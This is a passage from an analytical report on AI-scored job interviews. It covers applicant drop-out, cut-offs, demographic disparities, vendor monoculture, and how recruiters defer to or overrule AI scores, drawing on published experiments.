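Recruiters may behave differently from customers, but an employer can run the same test. It would take pairs of applicants with nearly identical scores, randomly choose which one is listed first, and see whether those listed first get more interviews. A simpler check is to log which files recruiters open. If they open nearly every file down to rank 40 and almost none after that, the employer has a cut-off at 40, regardless of its policy.

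Low-ranked applicants sometimes get through when the ranked list is short. In earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, applicants in the bottom half made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. The pymetrics clients had an average of 2,404 applications per position, too many for people to read them all.

Reading order may also affect how well recruiters judge applicants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had four professional evaluators score recorded interviews in random order, about 250 each over 15 days. Their scores tended to rise over the day, and later scores were worse at predicting whether an applicant would find a new job. A recruiter who starts at the top of a ranking each morning reaches the lower-ranked applicants when this problem is worst. Four evaluators are too few to show how common the problem is, but the remedy is simple. The employer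 can use the score to decide which files recruiters must read, and then shuffle those files.

### Drop-out as a hidden cut-off

Some applicants never get a score because they don't take the AI interview. They miss the next stage just as low scorers do, but the employer's records show them as withdrawals. On the micro1 platform, about a quarter of invited applicants completed the AI interview.

Avery and colleagues measured how many applicants an interview drives away. Starting in April 2024, they advertised three real jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and received 3,296 applications. They told applicants they had passed the first stage and randomly assigned each person to one of three next steps. A control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 94 had to do a live video interview with a person, and 2,535 had to record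 answers to five questions with no interviewer present.

In the control group, 85% of applicants continued, compared with 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those invited to a recorded one. The rate for recorded interviews was 53% lower than the control group's, but the control group only had to click a link, so any interview would probably have caused some of the drop. The live interview is a fairer comparison, and it kept 28 percentage points more applicants than the recorded one, although the live group was small.

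The researchers also randomly varied whether applicants recorded video or only audio, and whether the invitation said that AI or the hiring team would assess their answers. Video lowered completion by 6 points. Telling applicants that AI would score them lowered it by 3 points, a drop small enough to be chance. The recording seems to have put people off much more than the AI scoring did. The result may therefore not apply to AI interviewers that hold a conversation, which most applicants preferred when given a choice in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment.

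Recorded interviews made the applicant pool smaller without making it better, because strong applicants left at about the same rate as everyone else. Among applicants whose résumé scores were in the top quarter, 89% continued in the control group and 40% in the recorded group. Among the most experienced 10%, the figures were 89% and 36%.

Men were 5 percentage points more likely than women to complete a recorded interview, while in the control group the two sexes were about equally likely to continue. The remaining pool was about 5 percentage points more male than the control group's, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Avery and colleagues found no similar pattern by race.

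To find out why people leave, the researchers showed 606 people with relevant skills an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. Those shown the recorded invitation guessed that 35% of applicants had been invited, compared with 21% among those shown the live one, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process as less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. An employer could invite fewer people and tell them how many it has invited, but it would first have to narrow the field without the AI interview, which would mean bringing back the résumé filter.

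In the earlier illustration, suppose only 400 of the 1,000 applicants complete the AI interview, and those who leave are as good as those who stay. If the employer still advances the 100 highest scorers, it keeps about 20 of the 100 best applicants, compared with 27 when everyone takes part. The process looks more generous in the employer's own figures because a quarter of the people with scores advance, but only a tenth of all applicants do. An auditor should therefore calculate this rate from all applications.

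### Scores by sex and race

Avery and colleagues also had an AI and four human evaluators score the recorded answers of 1,019 applicants. The AI had been trained on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts, and it worked only from transcripts. The evaluators watched or listened to the recordings and used the same criteria, without knowing about the AI scores. Their scores and the AI's correlated at .43.

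The table gives average scores in standard deviations above or below the mean, and each group's share of the applicants in the top quarter.

| Group | Share of those scored | AI score | Human score | Share of AI top quarter | Share of human top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 41% | +0.14 | −0.05 | 52% | 37% |
| Men | 59% | −0.10 | +0.05 | 48% | 63% |
| Underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic | 32% | +0.12 | −0.09 | 37% | 30% |
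| Other applicants, mostly white and Asian | 68% | −0.06 | +0.06 | 63% | 70% |

The AI scored women and underrepresented minorities higher than the evaluators did, and scored men and other applicants lower. This gap widened with a stricter cut-off, and women made up 58% of the AI's top tenth. The evaluators gave so many identical scores that their top tenth and top quarter had the same pass mark.

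It is unclear whether the evaluators' shortlist or the AI's was fairer. The evaluators' was closer to the make-up of the applicant pool, but that would be a sign of fairness only if the groups' answers were equally good, which nobody knows. The evaluators could see or hear the applicants, so they may have held sex or race against some of them, but they also had information about delivery that a transcript leaves out.

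Avery and colleagues checked the applicants' LinkedIn profiles a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7 percentage point higher chance of a new job or role, compared with 4 points for a human score. In a model with both scores, the human score added almost nothing, though the difference between the two was only weakly significant. One reason may be that the human evaluators let the first answer influence how they scored the rest. Their scores for later questions correlated with the first at more than .80, compared with about .5 for the AI.

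These results favour the AI, but its score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. Finding a job is also different from doing it well. And more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the platform, so some of the employers who later hired or rejected these applicants may have relied on the same algorithm. If so, the score would partly be predicting decisions that the algorithm had influenced.

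An employer that audits a cut-off by race needs to check each position separately, because the overall ratio can miss disparities in particular jobs. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of .90, which is above the .80 threshold that US regulators usually use. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below .80 for Black applicants.

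### Applicants who already have a job

People with jobs can more easily refuse an AI interview. In a survey of 6,731 people by the vendor Use.AI, 29% of employed applicants had withdrawn from a hiring process because of an AI interview, compared with 14% of unemployed ones (Cawley, 2026, *Employed job seekers are shunning companies which use AI interviews*). If that is right, an employer trying to hire people away from its competitors risks losing the largest share of its applicants.

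Other evidence is less clear. In Avery and colleagues' survey, people who expected many interviews or a high wage elsewhere were no less willing to complete a recorded interview. AI interviews also let people who work during the day interview at night. About 24% of those run by the recruiting software company Ribbon take place between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., according to Black Enterprise.

Estimates of how many people refuse AI interviews vary widely. Greenhouse found that 38% of job seekers had walked away from a hiring process over an AI interview, and recorded video scored by AI was the most common reason. In the UK, 30% told Greenhouse they had done so, but only 11% of workers told the career-services firm Careerminds they would, according to TechRadar's *'It would make me think twice about applying'*. TechCentral.ie reports that 8% of job seekers in the UK and Ireland would refuse outright.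 Money Talks News reports that 4% opted out at one HireVue client.

Greenhouse's 38% and HireVue's 4% conflict less than they seem to, because the first includes anyone who ever walked away from any employer, while the second comes from a single employer that offered an alternative. An employer can get a better answer by asking on the application form whether applicants have a job, then comparing completion rates between those who do and those who don't.

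An employer can also offer a human interview to anyone who prefers one, an option that 46% of job seekers in Greenhouse's survey wanted. With 1,000 applicants and hour-long interviews, this would take 40 hours if 4% accepted and 220 hours if 22% did, the share who chose a human interviewer in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment.

### One vendor, many employers

An applicant who fails one employer's cut-off can usually try another employer, but that second chance is worth less if both use the same vendor. In a Stanford-led study, Bommasani and colleagues examined 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Money Talks News discusses the study in an article about HireVue, but the data come from pymetrics's games, not from interviews. pymetrics supplied the data and had no right to veto the results.

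Applicants played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every job. pymetrics stored the results and reused them for any other application within 330 days. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. Sometimes two employers shared a model, so an applicant to both got the same score. Usually the models differed, but they scored the same stored results, so someone who did badly with one model was more likely to do badly with the next.

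Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. pymetrics rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so the figure would be about 3% if each result were independent. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. The researchers' own comparison, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, also shows more repeated rejection than chance would produce.

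Part of the excess may be due to real differences between applicants. A weak applicant would fail repeatedly even if ten employers judged each application independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of quality, so they couldn't separate this from the effect of sharing a vendor. They point out that repeated rejection was no more common than expected by chance in an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. But the designers of that experiment made the fictitious applicants equally appealing, which removed the differences that would cause repeated rejection among real people.

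A simulation gives better evidence that the rejected applicants had a chance with other models. pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But an applicant would have to try 25 models to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' results were independent.

Some philosophers and economists doubt that a shared algorithm does much harm overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not employers share an algorithm, though probably not the same people. An applicant rejected by one employer can still get the next job, because higher-ranked candidates have already taken other jobs. This argument works when employers rank candidates and go down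 the list until they have filled their vacancies. It is weaker when they use a fixed cut-off, because an applicant who scores below the cut-off stays below it however many others have found work.

AI interviews may cause less repeated rejection than games do, because applicants usually answer new questions for each employer. But if speech recognition software wrongly transcribes an applicant's speech because of their accent, it will probably do so in every interview that uses it. Employers should ask their vendor whether it reuses answers or scores from other employers, and for how long. They should also make sure the second route for low scorers doesn't depend on the same vendor's software.

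## How closely recruiters follow the score

An employer that sets a lenient cut-off, or none, relies on recruiters to spot the good applicants among those with low scores. If recruiters go only by the score, they will reject those applicants one stage later.

Few studies look at how recruiters respond to AI interview scores in particular. Most of the experiments used résumés or short written profiles, where a person can check a recommendation in a minute or less. Checking an interview score takes longer, so recruiters may follow it more closely than these experiments suggest.

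### Why recruiters defer

A recruiter can read a grade of 2 out of 5 in a second, but checking it against the transcript takes about ten minutes, and most transcripts will probably confirm the grade. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) lists the conditions in which people use mental shortcuts: complex decisions, limited attention, uncertain information and a wish to have less to decide. All of these apply to recruiters with hundreds of applicants.

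A score of 3.4 out of 5 also looks more objective than a recruiter's impression of an applicant, even if a language model produced the score by reading the same answers. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 US recruiting professionals about their use of generative AI. One of them, a chief executive, had been reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on the team already knew her. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, she did well on a take-home assessment, and the executive hired her. The executive thought it very important that ChatGPT was "not biased", but one good result can't establish that.

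Recruiters need a reason to disagree with a score, but usually not to agree with it. If a recruiter advances an applicant who scored 2 and the applicant does badly, a manager can ask why the recruiter ignored the score. If the recruiter rejects a low-scoring applicant who would have been excellent, nobody finds out. Pressure from management can add to this. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that her company was asking staff to use generative AI, and another's employer was making increased AI use a corporate goal for the next year. Neither employer was telling recruiters to accept the AI's recommendations, but such a goal makes ignoring them harder to defend.

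### When agreement is an error

Agreeing with a score is an error only if the recruiter had evidence against it. Suppose a score is right for 80 out of 100 applicants, and a recruiter working alone would judge 70 correctly. A recruiter who always follows the score makes 20 mistakes instead of 30. Those 20 mistakes don't show automation bias, because the recruiter chose the more accurate method.

Suppose that for eight of the 20, the transcript clearly contradicts the score. A recruiter who reads those eight transcripts and still accepts the scores shows automation bias. A recruiter who never opens them is harder to judge. Nobody knows in advance which eight to check, so finding them means reading all 100 transcripts. That takes about 17 hours, or about two hours for each mistake corrected. An employer may reasonably decide that this takes too long, but then it can't claim that its recruiters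 check every score.

Readers can learn little from how often recruiters follow an AI without also knowing how often the AI was right and what else the recruiters could see.

### Dell'Acqua's experiment

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop checking it. He begins with a mathematical model in which an applicant is either suitable or unsuitable, and the AI gives the recruiter a signal between 0 and 1 that is higher for applicants who are more likely to be suitable. The recruiter can trust the signal or check the application, which takes effort C and always reveals the truth. Because a correct decision is worth 1, the recruiter checks only when the risk of a mistake is at least C.

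If half of all applicants are suitable, the probability that an applicant with signal s is suitable is

s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

where a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, the signal carries no information and the probability is always one half.

Suppose an applicant has a signal of 0.7, and the recruiter finds checking worth the effort only when the risk of a mistake is above 10%. If the AI's precision is 2, the applicant has a 70% chance of being suitable. The risk of a mistake is 30%, so the recruiter checks and makes the right decision. If the precision is 4, the chance that the applicant is suitable rises to 93%. The recruiter then skips the check, and about 7% of such decisions are wrong. Decisions about applicants like this one are therefore less accurate with the more precise AI.

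The recruiter in this example can reasonably skip the check, because removing a 7% risk of a mistake isn't worth the effort to them. The employer would prefer the check, because it wants accurate decisions and doesn't have to do the extra work.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. If recruiters who check are right only 80% of the time, they would do better to trust an AI that is right 93% of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this simplification and expects the same tension in a more realistic model.

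To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform, paying them an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew which applicants were good enough at maths.

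He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. Everyone judged the first four applications without AI, and those assigned an AI then used it for the other 40. After each of the first 12 applications, recruiters learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the last 32, which had no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

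The table adds the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI assistance | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Followed the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72.3% | – | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Near-perfect AI | over 99% | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

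Recruiters with the weaker AI were one percentage point more accurate than those with the stronger AI, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that accounts for how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on which recruiter characteristics Dell'Acqua controlled for.

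The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds, or 50%, longer on each application than those without AI. Dell'Acqua also counted clicks to measure how much of each application recruiters opened, and the counts barely differed between the groups.

Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's benefit to experienced recruiters. The AI raised their accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters. However, both estimates are so imprecise that the two groups may not really differ.

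### What remains of the popular account

The experiment became known as a warning that good AI makes people lazy. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* called the results "clear and striking" and said that recruiters with the weaker AI learned its weaknesses and improved. Ethan Mollick wrote in his book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

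The paper's tables don't support much of this. Recruiters with the stronger AI were about 2 points more accurate than those without AI, but that gap could be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI were 3.3 points more accurate than those without AI in the first half of the main task and 3.1 points more accurate in the second, so they didn't improve with practice, except perhaps during the training rounds. Recruiters with the stronger AI spent about as long on each application as those without AI, so the difference in time arose because recruiters with the weaker AI slowed down.

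Collins (2024) reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that the stronger of two AIs was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as that AI alone. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks instead of trying to keep them alert.

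The follow rates support him. For every 100 applications, recruiters with the stronger AI departed from its recommendation 26 times. The AI was right 85% of the time and the recruiters 74%, so about 18 of those departures must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and about eight must have corrected a mistake. The recruiters also accepted about seven of the AI's 15 mistakes. Some of that may be automation bias, but the recruiters wrongly rejected the AI's advice more than twice as often as they wrongly accepted it.

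By the same calculation, recruiters would have had to correct about 24 of the weaker AI's 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The 53% follow rate for that group may not measure how often they followed the AI.

Collins also points out that the recruiters were told more than the accuracy figures. They were told that the stronger AI performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and that the weaker one performed "well" with "some" mistakes. Any of these differences could have affected how people behaved. He doubts that a repeat of the experiment would reproduce the effect on accuracy, but he is more optimistic about the effect on time and effort.

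Recruiters probably take longer over each application when they hear that the AI is mediocre. This is the only part of the popular account that still seems right, and it isn't a reason to buy a worse AI.

Collins's advice depends on the employer knowing that the AI is right 85% of the time and that its own recruiters are right less often, and few employers know either figure for their AI interviews. The recruiters in this experiment also judged short written profiles on a single skill, while a full interview gives people more chance to notice something the AI missed.

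### Biased recommendations

Following an AI can pass on a bias against a particular group, even if it makes decisions more accurate on average. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with résumés in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They recruited 575 US participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 528 provided usable data. Participants didn't have to be recruiters, and most had little or no hiring experience.

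In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview. Two applicants were white men, two were equally qualified men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and the fifth was unqualified. Participants did one round without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched what the researchers had measured in real language models. In a severely biased round, the AI recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

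Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white applicants were the majority in the rounds for well-paid jobs.

| AI recommendations | White majority among those chosen |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 90% |
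| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its preferences almost exactly. When it was severely biased, the results were similar for low-paid jobs. Participants chose a majority of white applicants in 85% of rounds when the AI favoured white applicants, and in 14% when it favoured the other group. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in response to some of them.

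The 90% figure is the share of rounds in which white applicants took most of the three places. Across all rounds, that works out at about 63% of the people chosen, compared with half when there was no AI. The effect on an individual applicant was still large. Without AI, each qualified applicant had about a 75% chance of selection. With the AI severely biased towards white applicants, that chance rose to 95% for a white applicant and fell to 55% for an equally qualified applicant from the other group.

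Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people can't adequately identify and correct AI bias. The experiment shows that bias can pass through human reviewers, but it doesn't show that those reviewers ignored evidence. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so nothing in the résumés gave participants a reason to reject the recommended one. The bias would have been obvious only to someone comparing many decisions, and each participant saw just one severely biased round.

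The AI never recommended the unqualified applicant, so the researchers could not count how many participants would accept a plainly bad recommendation, which would have been a stricter test. Participants still chose him in 15% of rounds, which suggests that some of them read the résumés in a hurry. The researchers left those rounds out of the results.

In real hiring, many applicants near a cut-off are about equally good. When the score breaks these ties, a small bias in it can decide who advances, even if recruiters would catch every obvious mistake.

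### Recruiters who can ignore the AI

Professional recruiters in Denmark followed an AI's recommendations much less closely. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. These recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each job. In 2023, Jobindex introduced software that first shows them a list of 100 recommended candidates. They can work through the list or go straight to their own search. Across 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025, they skipped the list for 21,695 (37%).

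Kaya and Bogers compared women's and men's chances of being contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and a ratio below 1 means women had a lower chance. For the AI, they calculated what the ratio would be if Jobindex simply contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
| --- | --- |
| Top of the AI's list | .70 |
| Contacted when recruiters skipped the list | .81 |
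| Contacted from the AI's list | .79 |
| Contacted through recruiters' own searches after using the list | .88 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the list | .85 |

Recruiters corrected part of the list's skew towards men when they chose from it, and more of it when they then searched for themselves. The overall ratio of .85 is closer to the .88 for recruiters' own searches than to the .79 for the AI's list. As a rough estimate, this implies that only about a quarter of the people they contacted came from the list.

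Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for variety, consciously or not. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, which makes it less likely that recruiters deliberately favoured women. They may instead have judged the CVs differently from the AI. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photos.

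In this non-randomised study, recruiters decided when to skip the list, often because of a job's industry or difficulty, so the gap between .81 and .85 may be due to the jobs rather than the AI. The gap is .063 in the paper's text but .041 according to its table. The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, including many who weren't qualified for the job. Kaya works for Jobindex.

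The contrast with Wilson and colleagues' experiment arises partly because the Danish recruiters were choosing among people with different qualifications, so they often had a reason to disagree with the AI. They also had a familiar search tool that turned up other candidates. A recruiter with a ranked list of AI interview scores has no comparable tool and has to open the low scorers' files one at a time.

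Other research shows that people don't always defer to AI. Kaya and Bogers cite a study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. In another study they cite, people chose from AI-generated lists balanced by gender. The balancing reduced gender bias in some professions, but in others people's strong preferences prevailed.

### From résumés to interviews

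The best evidence on AI interview scores comes from the micro1 experiments by Aka and colleagues. Recruiters who saw the AI interview report favoured applicants with good grades, but they don't seem to have gone by the grades alone. In the four-job experiment, just over half of their finalists had a grade below Mid-level in at least one skill. To the extent that recruiters relied on the AI, they seem to have been right to do so, because their finalists did better in the hiring manager's interview.

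The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed between September and December 2025 described less careful use. Most insisted they made the decisions themselves. But one said she didn't need to double-check which applicants her AI filter removed. Another moved the 15% of applicants an AI agent approved to the next interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the software did what she told it to. A third recorded and transcribed his interviews with candidates but said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

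These accounts can't show how common such habits are. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their 22 participants, and they looked only for people who used generative AI in hiring. The participants also described their own behaviour, and some may have made it sound more careful than it was.

Most of the interview tools they described took notes on conversations between people and didn't score the answers. But AI-written summaries create a problem for scores too. A recruiter who doubts a score of 2 may read the summary to save time. If the same model produced both from the same faulty transcript, the summary will probably repeat the mistake, and the recruiter will then believe the score has been checked.

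Recruiters can also follow an AI by accepting the standard it uses. One director told Surati and colleagues that his team had used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. Its seventh item didn't belong, and the interviewers hadn't asked candidates about it, but it still affected how the team ranked them. Checking each grade against the rubric wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the error was in the rubric.

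Relying on AI may also leave recruiters less able to check it. Several participants were reluctant to read long résumés themselves, and one junior recruiter worried that she couldn't do her job without ChatGPT. Recruiters who seldom assess answers themselves will have less practice to draw on when a score looks wrong. If their skills fade, they may agree with the AI more often even if its scores don't improve.

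## What happens when recruiters overrule the score

Recruiters can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore a score that is more accurate than their own judgement. This is harder to spot than automation bias because a recruiter who often disagrees with the software looks careful.

### A teaching fellowship in Ghana

A non-profit organisation in Ghana places recent graduates in poor rural schools for two years. Applicants write six short essays on topics such as what an excellent education is or how they overcame a challenge. Evaluators, who are staff or former fellows, grade each essay from 1 to 5 against a written rubric. Applicants with at least 18 of the 30 points get an invitation to a day of in-person assessment. Different evaluators run that day, and the essay grades no longer count. Everyone who averages at least 50 out of 100 gets an offer.

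Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, randomly assigned 697 applications from 2023 to three procedures. In the first, evaluators' grades determined who was invited to an assessment day. In the second, evaluators graded each essay, saw the grade from GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and then entered the final grade that counted. In the third, GPT-4's grades determined who was invited. The people running the assessment day didn't know which procedure had selected each applicant.

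| Share of all applications | Evaluators alone (194) | Evaluators shown GPT-4's grade (328) | GPT-4 alone (175) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invited | 59% | 66% | 93% |
| Attended | 28% | 33% | 48% |
| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted it | 15% | 16% | 26% |

After adjusting for differences between applicants and evaluators, Awuah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 alone raised hiring by 10.9 percentage points, or 73%. Showing GPT-4's grades to evaluators raised hiring by 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

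Evaluators mostly kept their own grades. Their first grade matched GPT-4's for 36% of the essays. When it didn't, their final grade still differed from GPT-4's 80.6% of the time. This figure includes cases where they moved partway, such as from a 2 to a 3 after seeing a 4, but they changed their grade at all in only 28.5% of disagreements. They were more willing to lower a grade than to raise one, overriding 87% of the GPT-4 grades that were higher than their own and 45% of those that were lower. The assistance also added 13% to 17% to the time they spent on each essay.

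### More invitations or better ones

GPT-4 graded more generously than the evaluators, with an average grade of 3.7 compared with their 3.0. Because the pass mark stayed at 18, it invited many more people. The organisation leaves places empty when it can't find enough good candidates, so more invitations could produce more hires even if GPT-4 were no better than the evaluators at telling strong applicants from weak ones.

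By a rough calculation, inviting more people could explain about three quarters of the gain. If evaluators had lowered their pass mark until they invited 93% of applicants, and the extra people had done as well as those they did invite, hiring would have risen from 14.9% to 23.3%, compared with 26.3% with GPT-4. The extra people would have had lower grades, so they might have done worse, but evaluators' grades barely predicted how applicants did on the assessment day (a correlation of .07).

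GPT-4's generous scoring didn't bring many weak candidates to the assessment day. Among applicants who attended, 81% of those it had selected got an offer, compared with 73% of those selected by evaluators alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In both cases, the organisation assessed just under two people for each one it hired.

There is also evidence that GPT-4 ranked applicants better. The next table shows how often the applicants with the highest grades under each procedure got offers. The figures for the top groups are approximate because each is the average for evaluators alone plus the estimated effect of the procedure.

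| Applicants by grade | Evaluators alone | Evaluators shown GPT-4's grade | GPT-4 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone invited | 35% | 38% | 42% |
| Top 50 | 32% | 40% | 49% |
| Top 30 | 31% | 43% | 57% |
| Top 10 | 33% | 61% | 71% |

The applicants whom evaluators graded highest did no better than the others they invited. The applicants GPT-4 rated highest did much better, and its lead over evaluators alone is statistically significant in all three top groups. But these groups are small, and the three top tens contain only 63 people in total, even with ties.

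The middle column is the most relevant to an employer that wants to keep people involved. Its figures don't differ significantly from those on either side, so the assistance may have improved the ranking without raising hiring much, because evaluators still invited only 66% of applicants. An employer in that position could try lowering the pass mark before removing its evaluators.

GPT-4's grades also correlated better with results on the assessment day, at .35 compared with .07 for the evaluators' grades. But this comparison favours GPT-4, because a narrower range of grades weakens a correlation, and the pass mark cut off the bottom 41% of applicants by evaluators' grades but only the bottom 7% by GPT-4's. When Awuah and colleagues used both sets of grades to predict the results of all 247 people who attended, they couldn't show that GPT-4's were the better predictor. With their full set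 of controls, the evaluators' grades added useful information of their own.

GPT-4 therefore probably chose somewhat better, but most of the 73% seems to come from its lenient grading. A different model would have changed the result. The researchers had three other models grade the same essays, and their averages ranged from 3.07 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.51 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. An average of 3.07 gives a typical applicant 18.4 points, barely above the pass mark, while GPT-4's average gives 22.2. An employer that changes its scoring model without adjusting the cut-off may change how many people it rejects.

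The version of GPT-4 in the experiment dates from March 2023, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurately current models grade. The evaluators' behaviour is more likely to carry over. But they graded essays and had the same text as GPT-4, while a recruiter with a recording has more information than a model that grades the transcript. The study also covers hiring but doesn't measure how well anyone taught.

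### Written reasons and AI-written essays

For half of the assisted applications, evaluators saw GPT-4's grade with an explanation, including why the grade wasn't one step higher or lower. The explanations made evaluators follow the grades more often, but only for essays applicants had written themselves.

Many applicants had used a language model. Detection software classified 45% of the essays as AI-written, and 32% of applications consisted entirely of such essays. The software is probably reliable, since it flagged none of the essays from the year before ChatGPT became available. GPT-4 and the evaluators both graded AI-written essays higher than others, but the gap was smaller for the evaluators and shrank as they gained experience. The evaluators overrode GPT-4's grade for about 58% of AI-written essays and 50% of the others.

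Awuah and colleagues suggest that the evaluators saw AI use as a sign of laziness or dishonesty and lost trust in a tool that didn't penalise it. The rubric didn't mention AI use, so evaluators who penalised it were applying a rule of their own.

Their suspicion doesn't seem to have been justified. When GPT-4 graded alone, it invited nearly everyone to the assessment day, so the results show who could pass when almost no one was screened out first. About 43% of applicants with wholly AI-written applications got an offer, compared with 37% of the rest. When evaluators saw GPT-4's grades and made the final decision, the figures were 16% and 29%. The 43% is imprecise because it is based on only about 60 applications, but nothing suggests that these applicants were worse.

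In other settings, discounting AI-written text might make sense. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that writes cover letters on a freelancing website and found that it improved the letters of weaker writers most. A good letter written with such a tool is weaker evidence that its author writes well. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* reports that AI help favoured weaker candidates slightly overall, though the result was only marginally significant. According to a summary by Columbia Business School, AI mostly helped the less skilled in English-speaking countries, while elsewhere it mostly helped experts express themselves, which made them easier to identify. An employer that wants to discount AI-written text should test whether the discount improves its choices and, if it does, write it into the rubric so that it applies to every applicant.

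### Managers who overruled a job test

Unlike the Ghanaian experiment, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) tracks people after they are hired, using records from 15 companies that adopted the same job test. The jobs were simple and repetitive, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm based on the performance of earlier workers rated them green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the rating and could ignore it.

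The test itself was useful. After a site introduced it, new hires stayed about 25% longer. The median worker in these jobs left after 99 days, and several weeks of that time could be paid training, so companies cared a lot about turnover.

Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers who departed from the test made better hires. They start from a simple model in which a manager values an applicant at

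(1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the company, b is anything else that appeals to the manager, and k is the weight the manager gives to b. The manager can't observe a directly but has some private information about it, for instance from an interview. A manager with a k of 0 hires a yellow applicant over a green one only when that information outweighs the test, so these exceptions improve hiring. As k rises, the manager also makes exceptions for people who merely appeal to them, and the quality of hires falls. The company can't see k. But if the managers who make the most exceptions also make the worst hires, private information can't be the only reason for the exceptions.

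To count exceptions fairly, the researchers divided the number each manager made by the most that manager could have made. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. The yellow applicant was hired over four greens, which makes four exceptions. If the manager had hired two yellows, each would have been hired over five greens, making ten exceptions. The manager's exception rate is therefore 4/10, or .40. The average across the 445 managers was about .22.

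Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. When the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, employment was 6% to 7% shorter, or only about a week for a typical worker, even among managers at the same site with similar applicants. The effect on the test's benefits looks larger. The test lengthened employment by about 25% at a site with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a site one standard deviation above average.

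In data on output per hour from six of the companies, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers had accepted shorter employment in return for more productive workers.

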